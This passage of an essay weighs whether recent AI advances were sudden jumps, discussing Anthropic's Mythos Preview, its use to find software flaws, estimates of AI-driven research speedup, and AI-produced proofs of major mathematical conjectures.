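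If Anthropic's account is right, the jump is evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because a few researchers at one company surprised an industry that was watching closely. The jump was seven months, which matters more in a field that moves this fast, but it was still much smaller than the one in Go, where DeepMind finished perhaps 8 to 10 years ahead of the old pace.

The effect of money is easier to see in how people used the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that would search their own software for flaws. Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws at 21 notable organisations in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Earlier models might have found many of these flaws if somebody had paid for the search, so the increase may partly reflect spending rather than a jump in the ability to find flaws.

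Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is among the most heavily inspected programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. This is only one example, but it fits the neglect explanation, which predicts many discoveries in software that few people had examined and almost none in software inspected as closely as curl.

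### Could AI supply the extra researchers?

Anthropic makes an argument much like Christiano's about its own work. It thinks a model with narrow skills is unlikely to speed up AI research dramatically, because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving AI systems. But a model that can do a researcher's job in general would make a new kind of surge possible, because a company could multiply its research staff by running more copies, without hiring anyone.

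This had not happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, though the answers varied widely. The company calculates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at full scale. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a gain in productivity about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply

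$$4^{\,\ln 2/\ln 40}\approx1.3,$$

or 30% faster progress. An outside estimate from the same survey is about 75%, so the answer depends heavily on how much one thinks computing power limits research. On Anthropic's figures, even a very large supply of artificial researchers would have a muted effect until computing power grew as well.

### Mathematics

Famous problems in mathematics attract many talented people, most of whom work with little computing power. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that its models had produced of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. The same month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a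 central problem in theoretical computer science that specialists had worked on for many years.

A shortage of people can't explain these results. A shortage of computing power might, since no mathematics department had a budget like OpenAI's. But the money would have been useless in 2015, when no program could have used it to produce such a proof. As in Go, the decisive methods came from outside the field. AI companies had developed them for general use, and they worked well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof.

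Outsiders did have some warning. One of the three measures that Epoch AI found to have accelerated was an index of mathematical tests, so by April 2026 it was clear that models were improving quickly at mathematics. But the tests could not show when a particular conjecture would be settled. A proof that is mostly finished may not be publishable, so steady improvement in the models could produce a sudden run of solved problems. Working out how much of that run came from spending would require the cost of all the failed attempts as well as the successful proofs.
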